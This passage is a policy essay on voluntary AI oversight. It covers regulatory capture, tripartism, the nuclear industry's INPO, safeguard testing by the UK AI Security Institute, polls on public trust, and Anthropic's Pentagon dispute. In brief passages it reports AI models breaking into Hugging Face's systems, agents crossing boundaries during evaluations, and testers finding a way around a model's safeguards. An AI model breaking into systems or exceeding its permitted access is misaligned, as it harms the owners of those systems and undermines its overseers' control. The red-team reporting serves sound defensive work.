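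The six signatories of the accord release new models often and can expect to meet the same officials for some time, so AI oversight has the repeated dealings that tit for tat relies on. It mostly lacks a strict option, because the accord contains no penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators can "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks", which suggests that Clayton's dialogue would work better if a legal duty to report incidents backed it. Tit for tat also punishes a company only after the harm has happened. This limit matters more for AI than for most pollution, because punishment comes too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

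### Why the same conditions allow capture

The conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage regulatory capture. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they regulated few companies, dealt with a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors to the same companies, or hired many inspectors from the industry. This finding could mean that the agencies had learned to cooperate productively or that they had become too lenient.

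People who deal with each other repeatedly can also learn, slowly and at little risk, whether the other would accept a corrupt bargain. Ayres and Braithwaite note that police corruption is more common in the control of gambling and prostitution, where officers keep meeting the same offenders, than in burglary cases. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors, limit their discretion or make one agency responsible for several industries, but each of these also makes cooperation harder.

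In Ayres and Braithwaite's model of capture, an official comes to give some weight to the company's interests as well as the public's. A little sympathy can be useful, since it stops officials from harassing companies that already comply. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", but it wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's stricter test, because the public gains.

The same sympathy also protects cheats. Suppose that in the pollution example 25 tons are worth $1 million to the public. Strict enforcement then gains the public $1 million and costs the company an extra $2 million, whether or not the company complies. An official who gives the company's interests more than a third of the total weight will stop being strict with anyone. But if officials aren't strict with cheats, companies lose their reason to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that professional norms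 can help officials distinguish honest companies from cheats, for example if colleagues disapprove of both harassing the former and letting the latter off.

### A third seat at the table

Their main remedy is tripartism, which gives a public-interest group three things:

- all the information that the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute the company.

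In a factory, for instance, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, receive the inspection report and could take the company to court if the inspector didn't. A company that wanted lenient treatment would then have to win over both the representative and the inspector. If the leaders of the representative's group became too friendly with the company, their members could replace them, or another group could take its place.

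A group might also be too aggressive. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding a group encourages it to be aggressive, because a group that can't tell whether a company is complying does best to demand strict enforcement every time. The evidence they cite is mixed. A later study by Scholz found that safety enforcement was less effective in US states where workers filed more complaints, though poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. The political scientist Joseph Rees found that workers' representatives on the joint safety committees he studied sometimes deferred to managers.

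Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991), the article behind that part of their book, calls the case for the idea "purely theoretical". A 1993 critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objects that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Braithwaite nevertheless claims in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, that regulation without a third party will be captured. The theory supports only the weaker claim that a third party makes capture harder.

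Ayres and Braithwaite don't require the group in this seat to have pure motives. They suggest, for example, that car rental companies could watch over the quality of cars. By that standard, hospitals, banks and electricity companies would be good candidates in AI oversight, since AI-assisted cyberattacks could harm them and they employ security specialists. Consumer groups and trade unions could speak for people with other concerns but would need money for technical advice. AI safety organisations have more of the relevant expertise, but some depend on donors who have also invested in developers, so they would have to disclose their ties. No single group suits every risk, which is a reason to award the seat for a fixed term under published criteria.

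The current plans offer much less than tripartism. The Super Intelligence Force is due to consult public interest groups, but that doesn't entitle a group to read an audit or negotiate a deadline. A right to sue would also be of little use, because the accord creates no legal duty to enforce. Until Congress creates one, the government could at least let a group publish an objection when it thinks officials have accepted too little.

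Secrecy is an obstacle, but the group wouldn't need a copy of everything. After security checks, its experts could read test results and incident reports in a secure room while the model weights stayed with the developer. A paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, includes a matrix that relates outsiders' access to frontier models to the risks involved (RUSI, 2026). The institute's summary, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

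Confidentiality still weakens tripartism. If the representative can't tell her members what she saw, they can't judge whether she served them well, and she may simply have become another insider. The government could reduce this problem by letting her publish her conclusions straight away and the details of each flaw once the company has fixed it.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The US nuclear industry has the best-known example of close contact that seems to have improved safety. Its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, on the recommendation of a panel that President Jimmy Carter had set up after the Three Mile Island accident (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. They joined because a serious accident at one plant could turn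 the public against all of them, which is what the title of the main scholarly account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to.

Engineers from INPO and other utilities inspect each plant about every two years. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that some 13,000 experts had taken part, and that chief executives receive the results personally. Ellis, a former head of the institute, lists numerical grades, confidentiality, peer pressure and insurance rates among the reasons it works. If a company doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. According to an industry executive's 2011 slides, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, pressure from INPO can lead to a plant's shutdown or a change of leadership. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it became stronger after senior executives reviewed it.

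INPO doesn't replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses plants and is legally responsible for checking that operators comply with federal rules. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the NRC treats INPO as a form of self-regulation. But the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

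INPO's results look good. Camacho cites 1998 research linking its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, and the United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since. It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), even an INPO executive gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

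INPO has also had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only its thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Lochbaum (2008) points out that INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that breaks the NRC's rules must already have fallen below INPO's. INPO therefore failed to correct every such plant in time.

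Frontier AI has only some of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Frontier AI under the accord |
|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Partly: it could bring stricter laws for all, but rivals might also win its customers |
| Companies inspect each other | No: they compete directly and guard their methods |
| Leaders see the results and can compare them | Partly: board committees are to receive audits, but there is no common grade |
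| Insurers use the results | No: the accord has no link to insurance |
| A regulator with legal powers stands behind the system | No |

Peer inspection would be especially hard to copy. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing each other their plants. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Google's models, they would learn a competitor's secrets, and regular exchanges could also raise antitrust problems. An independent auditor could compare the companies without passing on their methods.

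The missing regulator seems to me the more serious gap, because peer pressure works only on companies that want to belong. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The NRC plans to reduce inspections, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. A successful voluntary body can thus become an argument for weakening the regulator behind it. When a presidential commission considered an INPO for the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

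### What Britain's institute has gained

The work of Britain's AI Security Institute is good evidence that officials can learn a lot without legal powers. Its testers look for ways around a model's safeguards and help the developer strengthen them, as the institute describes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of this work in autumn 2025, and that developers had given the testers deep access to their systems.

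OpenAI let the institute test its safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with access that ordinary users don't have. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI says its responses included fixes to the product. Anthropic said government testers had found a general method of evading its safeguards, which led the company to redesign them instead of just blocking that method. The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to publish, but the accounts describe specific flaws and repairs, which makes them more convincing than general praise for the partnership.

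The public has also learned from the institute's testing. In December 2025 the institute published an overview of two years of results, covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and autonomous behaviour, among other subjects, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The US testing centre, CAISI, relies on similar agreements. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

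The British institute cannot force a developer to hand over a model, delay a release until tests are complete or fix what the testers find. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) covers a July 2026 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which praised the testers' technical ability but called for a separate regulator with powers to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model causes harm. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August, after AI agents had crossed boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law.

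If the law compels companies to open their systems, they may show only what it requires. Giving the legal powers to a separate regulator would reduce this risk because the testers could keep working informally with developers, much as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works with plant operators alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some risk would remain because the testers would still have to tell the regulator about a serious danger.

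### Contact without private interests

Oversight needs regular meetings, access to unreleased models, frank reports of failures and staff who understand the technology. The government gains no knowledge or skill when officials own shares in the companies or politicians take the companies' money, so it could end both practices and still learn everything that the British testers learned.

Careers are harder to separate from expertise. A tester who used to work for a developer can sell her shares and give up any right to return without losing her knowledge of how to test models. Limits on her next job may do more harm, because they could discourage good candidates from joining the government. People who work together for years will also develop some personal trust. The government can't prevent that and shouldn't want to, but it can keep records of meetings and send more than one official to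 them.

Visiting inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) work for the industry, but they have a reason to be strict because an accident at the plant they inspect would hurt their own employers. An official who owns shares in an AI developer has no such reason if disclosing a flaw would lower the share price.

Officials' private interests can make companies less candid. OpenAI may hesitate to describe a serious weakness to an official who owns Alphabet shares or hopes to work for Anthropic. The dialogue Clayton wants requires each company to trust that its secrets won't reach a competitor, and officials without a stake in any AI company can more easily earn that trust.

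## Why voluntary oversight depends on trust in the overseer

Companies are not the only ones who need to trust the officials. The accord itself, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), calls on each company to develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Critics think that close ties between officials and companies make this harder, even if no official ever does a company a favour. Their argument has five steps:

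1. Outsiders cannot inspect the models or the companies' internal controls.
2. A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the agreement.
3. Outsiders therefore rely on the overseer to tell them when something is wrong.
4. Ties to the companies give outsiders a reason to doubt that the overseer would do so.
5. Outsiders therefore give less weight to the overseer's reassurance, even when it is honest.

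"The overseer" here means the officials who check on the companies and report to the public, such as the Super Intelligence Force and the government's model testers.

### How well the steps hold up

Outsiders can test released models, but they see very little of unreleased ones or of the internal controls that make up most of the accord. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source platform, and Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed other incidents. Common Dreams cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Outsiders could not have counted these themselves.

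A company that breaks its promise can also face penalties outside the agreement, such as lawsuits and lost customers. But someone has to discover the broken promise first, which requires the same scarce information.

The overseer isn't the only source of information about failures, since companies, their employees and journalists also reveal them. The accord's auditors add less than expected because they report to a committee of the company's own board. The third step also leaves out the overseer's ability, since an overseer who cannot find a flaw gives the same false reassurance as one who hides it.

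Research on patent examiners shows that close ties can alter decisions, but nobody has shown this for AI oversight. Outsiders therefore have reason for doubt, but not for assuming the worst. After the White House lunch, Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, fairly criticized the secrecy when she complained of "another closed-door meeting". But she went well beyond what she could know when she said she was certain the public would see the consequences of whatever the participants had "schemed".

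The Trump administration has itself doubted potential evaluators because of their ties. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) reports that officials were sceptical of the groups best suited to evaluate AI models. Many of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Whether or not the officials were right about these groups, they reasoned much like the accord's critics.

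### A worked example

An overseer's reassurance is worth less the more likely the overseer is to hide bad news and the more it would hide. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of new models have a serious flaw. An independent overseer flags 90% of the flawed models, while a captured overseer flags only 30%. Both mistakenly flag 5% of the sound models.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. The independent overseer reports "no problem found" for 20 flawed models and 760 sound ones, so a model it has cleared has a 2.6% chance of being flawed (20 out of 780). The captured overseer clears 140 flawed models and the same 760 sound ones, so the chance is 15.6% (140 out of 900). That is only slightly better than the 20% that people would assume with no overseer.

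Suppose outsiders don't know which kind of overseer they have and think either equally likely. Across the two cases, 160 of the 1,680 cleared models are flawed, so outsiders should put the chance that a cleared model is flawed at 9.5%. This is slightly above the midpoint between 2.6% and 15.6% because a captured overseer clears more models, which makes each clearance slight evidence of capture.

If the overseer is in fact independent, outsiders now think the risk is almost four times as high as it is. A hospital that will use a model only if the chance of a serious flaw is 5% or less would accept a clearance from an overseer it knew to be independent. It would reject this clearance, because it would still put the chance of a flaw at 9.5%. To accept it, the hospital would have to put the chance that the overseer was captured at no more than one in six. Fairly mild suspicion can thus make an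 honest overseer's work useless to a cautious customer.

Doubt about the overseer's independence weakens its warnings much less than its approvals. When an independent overseer flags a model, the chance of a flaw is 82%, and outsiders who are unsure whether the overseer is independent should still put it at 75%. A warning can even be more convincing if it comes from a captured overseer, one that favours the company. If that overseer flagged 1% of sound models instead of 5%, its warnings would be right 88% of the time.

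These results depend heavily on how much capture reduces the detection of flaws, which nobody has measured for AI. If a captured overseer still flagged 80% of flawed models, outsiders who saw a 50% chance of capture would put the risk after a clearance at 3.8%, and the hospital would go ahead.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is outsiders' belief that the overseer will do its job honestly and well. Trustworthiness is whether it actually will. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim in public life should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. The example shows why. The table compares the risk that outsiders assume after a clearance with the real one:

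| | Independent overseer (real risk 2.6%) | Captured overseer (real risk 15.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders fully trust the overseer | They assume 2.6%, which is right | They assume 2.6%, which is far too low |
| Outsiders are unsure | They assume 9.5%, which is too high | They assume 9.5%, which is too low |

Trusting a captured overseer is usually more dangerous than distrusting an independent one. Distrust wastes the overseer's good work, but misplaced trust leads people to use a flawed model without taking precautions. If a government won more trust through better publicity while its officials kept their ties to AI companies, misplaced trust would become more common.

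Outsiders can misjudge whether an official is trustworthy because they don't see every conflict of interest, and some of what they see doesn't affect the official's decisions. An official has an apparent conflict when a reasonable, informed outsider would doubt her impartiality. For example, she may be deciding about a company where her brother works, even though she hardly speaks to him and would treat the company like any other. An official who secretly discusses a job with a developer while reviewing its test results has an actual conflict but no apparent one, so outsiders will trust his reassurance too much.

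Because this definition includes the word "informed", a person who suspects an official of owning shares that the official sold last year has not found an apparent conflict. The best answer to that suspicion is proof of the sale. When outsiders know the facts and still have good reason for doubt, the government has to change the situation, for example by giving the decision to someone else.

### Who needs to trust the overseer

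The public has little direct use for test results. People mainly decide whether to use AI products and whether to vote for candidates who want binding rules. They hear about officials' ties to AI companies from the news, usually without enough detail to tell a serious conflict from a trivial one.

Companies need to know whether their rivals are keeping the same promises. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord was signed, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "pacing" its progress sometimes meant not training a model. A company that holds back loses business if its rivals only pretend to be careful. If it suspects officials of going easy on a favoured rival, it has less reason to keep its own promises. Private contact between officials and executives encourages such suspicion. Eastland reports that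 Anthropic's Dario Amodei had a private dinner with Trump two days before the signing, and the other signatories could only guess whether the two men discussed the terms.

Rivals are better informed than the public because their engineers can test a competitor's released models and their new recruits may know how the competitor works. But they can't test its unreleased models, which matter most for a decision to hold back.

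Employees of the companies have more to lose. Suppose an engineer finds that her employer has hidden a failed safety test. She could lose her job and her shares if she reports it, so she will probably do so only if she expects an official to act on her report and keep her name secret. She may not expect either from an official who hopes to work for her chief executive. General confidence in the government won't help her much, because she needs to trust a particular person or office.

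If employees like her stay silent, distrust makes even an honest overseer less effective. Suppose the independent overseer in the example relied partly on such reports, and without them flagged only 70% of flawed models instead of 90%. The chance of a flaw in a cleared model would rise from 2.6% to 7.3%, even though the overseer was still independent. Some employees may go to the press instead. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A warning like that reaches voters but doesn't help a government tester find a particular flaw.

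Foreign governments have to decide whether to rely on American assurances about models that their citizens use. They have good reason to care, since one of the recent hacks by OpenAI's agents targeted an Australian government website. Britain has an institute that can test some models, but most countries have nothing comparable.

Conflict-of-interest rules would probably do least to reassure foreign governments. They would discount American assurances even if no American official owned shares in an AI company, because the United States wants its own companies to win. When Trump played down the new US channel with China for handling AI incidents, he asked why he would want to do anything when "we're leading". Foreign governments would gain more from seeing the test results or testing the models jointly with the Americans.

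### What the polls measure

Polls survey only the public, and most cover confidence in either the government or the companies. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers both. CBS News (2026) asked about government policy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) cover the people who run the companies. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, covers the companies' attention to safety.

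| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 US adults | Confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% had not too much or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% had not too much or none |
| CBS News | 13–15 May 2026; 2,064 US adults | Whether US government policy will make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways | Two-thirds answered certainly or probably not |
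| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Trust in "the leaders of AI companies" | 74% had not so much or none |
| Pew Research Center | November 2026; US adults | Confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% had confidence, less than in the other groups in the survey |
| Demand Progress | 24–25 November 2025; 2,257 likely voters | Trust in AI developers "to adequately prioritize safety" | 70% distrusted them and 12% trusted them |

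Confidence is clearly low, but the wording makes a large difference. Someone who doubts that the government can regulate AI "effectively" may think its officials are honest but lack the ability, and conflict-of-interest rules would do nothing to address that doubt.

The polls also differ on whether people trust the government or the companies less. In the Pew survey, more people lacked confidence in the government. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports the opposite result on data centres, from a survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026. 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society, compared with 59% for the national government.

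Two surveys found more trust in independent experts than in government or industry. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans in early October to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Experts outside both government and the industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency (33%) and AI companies (21%). Fathom's *AI Governance* also puts independent experts first, with 71%, but ranks technology companies (61%) above federal agencies (51%). People may well value the experts' independence, though they may just value their expertise.

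Support for regulation is not a measure of trust in the overseer. In the October survey on data centres, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In Britain, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to Ada Lovelace Institute polling reported by TechRound. People can want stricter rules because they fear cyberattacks, without objecting to officials' ties to AI companies, while those who strongly distrust officials can oppose giving them more power.

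A Morning Consult poll comes closest to measuring what voters think of these ties. It surveyed 1,800 registered voters on 17–19 December 2025 for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Of those surveyed, 54% thought the Trump administration was too close to "Big Tech" and 26% did not. According to Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026), 61% thought these companies had too much influence on policy in Washington. The poll shows that many voters think the administration is too close to these companies, but not that this makes them distrust the government's statements about AI safety. It also took place nine months before the accord.

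None of these polls isolates the effect of ties. Researchers could do so fairly easily with an experiment. They would show all participants the same official statement that a model had passed its tests, tell a random half that the responsible official owned shares in the developer, and compare how safe the two groups thought the model was.

Polling gives some reason to doubt that the current administration's ties to AI companies explain most of the distrust. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. In Pew's surveys, the share with low confidence in the government rose only from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. If these ties were the main cause, distrust would probably have risen more after Trump returned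 to office. But Biden's officials also had ties to the industry, so the comparison can't rule out that such ties affect trust.

### Results and appearances

Officials might reply that people should judge oversight by its results. Their strongest argument is that independence is useless without competence. In the example, an honest but unskilled overseer who flagged only 30% of flawed models would leave the same 15.6% risk as the captured one. Conflict-of-interest rules can also be too strict. If they drove away so many experts that the overseer flagged 50% of flawed models instead of 90%, a cleared model would have an 11.6% chance of a flaw. The hospital would then be worse off with this overseer, even if everyone trusted it, than with a skilled, independent one that people distrusted.

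Outsiders can rarely see the results of voluntary oversight. Serious accidents are uncommon, so several years without one would be unsurprising whether the overseer is independent or captured. Outsiders mostly see a series of reassuring statements, which become less convincing as they accumulate. If people start out thinking the overseer is equally likely to be independent or captured, and it then clears ten models in a row, they should lower the chance that it is independent from 50% to 19%. A single published warning would instead raise that chance to 69%.

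An overseer can earn trust through its results if it publishes the bad news it finds. Jay Clayton's public account of the visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted counts slightly in the task force's favour. But the accord doesn't require officials to publish such findings, and results can't fully make up for the appearance of bias when employees decide what to report partly by whom officials seem to favour.

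### Party loyalty

Distrust may also depend on party loyalty, whatever rules officials follow. Pew found that in 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats (including independents who lean towards each party) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. This reversal is hard to explain without the change of president.

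Opinions of the companies have also become more partisan, though not evenly. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's partisan gap was only one point in 2026, even though it had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

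Party loyalty explains the changes in confidence better than it explains why confidence is generally low. In both years, most supporters of the president's party lacked confidence in the government. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. Even among people who identify with a party, roughly three in ten said that neither was better equipped to handle it. Some of the Democrats' loss of confidence may also be a response to the administration's ties to AI companies, but the polls can't separate that from dislike of Trump.

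Conflict-of-interest rules are therefore unlikely to win over voters who distrust any government of the other party. They are more likely to persuade a hospital choosing a model, a company deciding whether to withhold one from release, or an engineer deciding whether to report a failed test. Each has a practical reason to find out whether an official has sold his shares, and may decide differently if he has.

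## Political favour and retaliation

An official who has sold all his shares can still favour a company that supports the president, or punish one that criticises him. Political standing can matter more to an AI developer than any official's shareholding, because the government is a large customer, influences which models companies may release, and can impose penalties. When the government turned against Anthropic in February 2026, the company estimated that it could lose at least half its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars of its total revenue that year.

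### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, a few months after awarding Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, the Pentagon demanded that it allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

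On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.

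On 27 February, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

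Emil Michael, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo he wrote three days after the two announcements. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions, and that it had questioned the use of its technology in an active operation. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

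Anthropic replied that the Pentagon tests each new model before deploying it, and that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model after that. Michael later said that the "approval role" referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the operation. In court, the government stopped defending the claim about interference during operations and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are opaque. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

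Thayer (2026) makes a better argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by a think tank aligned with Trump. He stresses the uncertainty the military faces when an important AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. An elected government also has a stronger claim than a company to decide which lawful operations to carry out. These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but they don't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why an aircraft maker couldn't use it for its civilian business.

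### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. It won in California on 27 August. On 25 September it lost 2–1 in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, whose decision National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises. The two courts reviewed different measures:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
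|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one law | The designation under the other law, which covers Pentagon work |
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

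The appeals court ruled that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The majority found no retaliation because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety.

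The two findings about the government's motive conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own work, the only action the appeals court had to review, but it can't explain a government-wide ban or a boycott by contractors. The timing fits either motive, since the ban came the day after Amodei's public refusal and on the day Hegseth's deadline expired.

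The officials' words are better evidence of retaliation, because Trump, Hegseth and Michael all cited Anthropic's attitude or public statements when they justified the measures. The Pentagon's earlier tolerance of Anthropic's advocacy is only weak evidence against retaliation, because most of that advocacy was about AI safety in general, whereas in 2026 the company was publicly resisting a demand from the Pentagon itself.

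It is less clear whether party politics played a part. In an internal memo, later published, Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. He wrote the memo when OpenAI, whose president had donated to Trump's main super PAC, was announcing its own Pentagon deal. No public document links the donation to the deal. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, but she did not rule on the company's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination.

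### From a rebuke to the signing

Trump attacked Amodei again between the two rulings. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Two days later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In the same post, quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he claimed to have stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and mocked him for posing as a "perfect little angel". The Associated Press article also reports that the administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models.

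David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, responded more mildly. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

Anthropic lost its appeal on Friday, 25 September. Amodei had dinner with Trump that Sunday and signed the accord on Tuesday. Eastland reports that, at the signing, Trump said Amodei "has been fantastic" and called on him to speak to reporters.

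There is no public record of what the two men discussed at dinner, and later events suggest that Anthropic did not sign to settle its dispute with the government. On 13 October, two weeks after the signing, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Amodei also had his own reasons to sign, since he had already committed Anthropic to outside evaluators. Trump's change of tone may owe more to the coming midterm elections than to anything Amodei offered.

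The episode does show how quickly a company's standing can change. Amodei went from a public target to an honoured guest in 15 days, without any formal decision that he or a competitor could have challenged. An election can also change a company's standing. Three days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats.

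### When an agreement is still voluntary

A company may not feel free to refuse voluntary oversight, even though a breach carries no legal penalty. One way to distinguish pressure from ordinary bargaining is to ask what the company would lose by refusing. Withholding something it had no right to, such as a new contract, is ordinary bargaining, but threatening to take away something it would otherwise have kept, such as the right to compete for government work or to trade with other businesses, is pressure. Judge Lin drew a similar line when she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose the broader measures.

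By this test, most of the signatures on the accord were probably voluntary. No public evidence shows that officials threatened companies that declined. Microsoft's chief executive, among others, attended the lunch without signing, and there is no sign that the government penalised his company for it. The accord also contains little that its signatories hadn't already promised. Anthropic's signature is the hardest to judge, because the company was still losing business over a government designation when it signed. The other signatories had also seen what happened to Anthropic. Judge Lin concluded that the government meant to make a public example of it, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors.

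Pressure may matter more after the signing than at it. A signatory that wants to reject a later request, leave the accord or say publicly that officials are neglecting their side of it would have to consider penalties unrelated to the accord. Legal penalties require a breach that the law defines in advance, but officials can informally penalise a company that kept all its promises and spare one that broke them.

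The appeals court's ruling adds to this pressure. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government may now be able to use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions, which can include safety controls, conflict with its operational needs. The accord calls on developers to control what their models do, but a developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous tasks could risk exclusion from Pentagon work if the Pentagon wants those tasks done. The ruling does not affect sales to civilian agencies, and Anthropic is still contesting it.

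### Effects on candour

A company's political standing can discourage it from reporting incidents, whether it is in or out of favour. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in repairs and bad publicity. If the company conceals the incident, it has a 20% chance of being found out, which would cost it $100 million. Concealment then costs $20 million on average, so the company does better to report.

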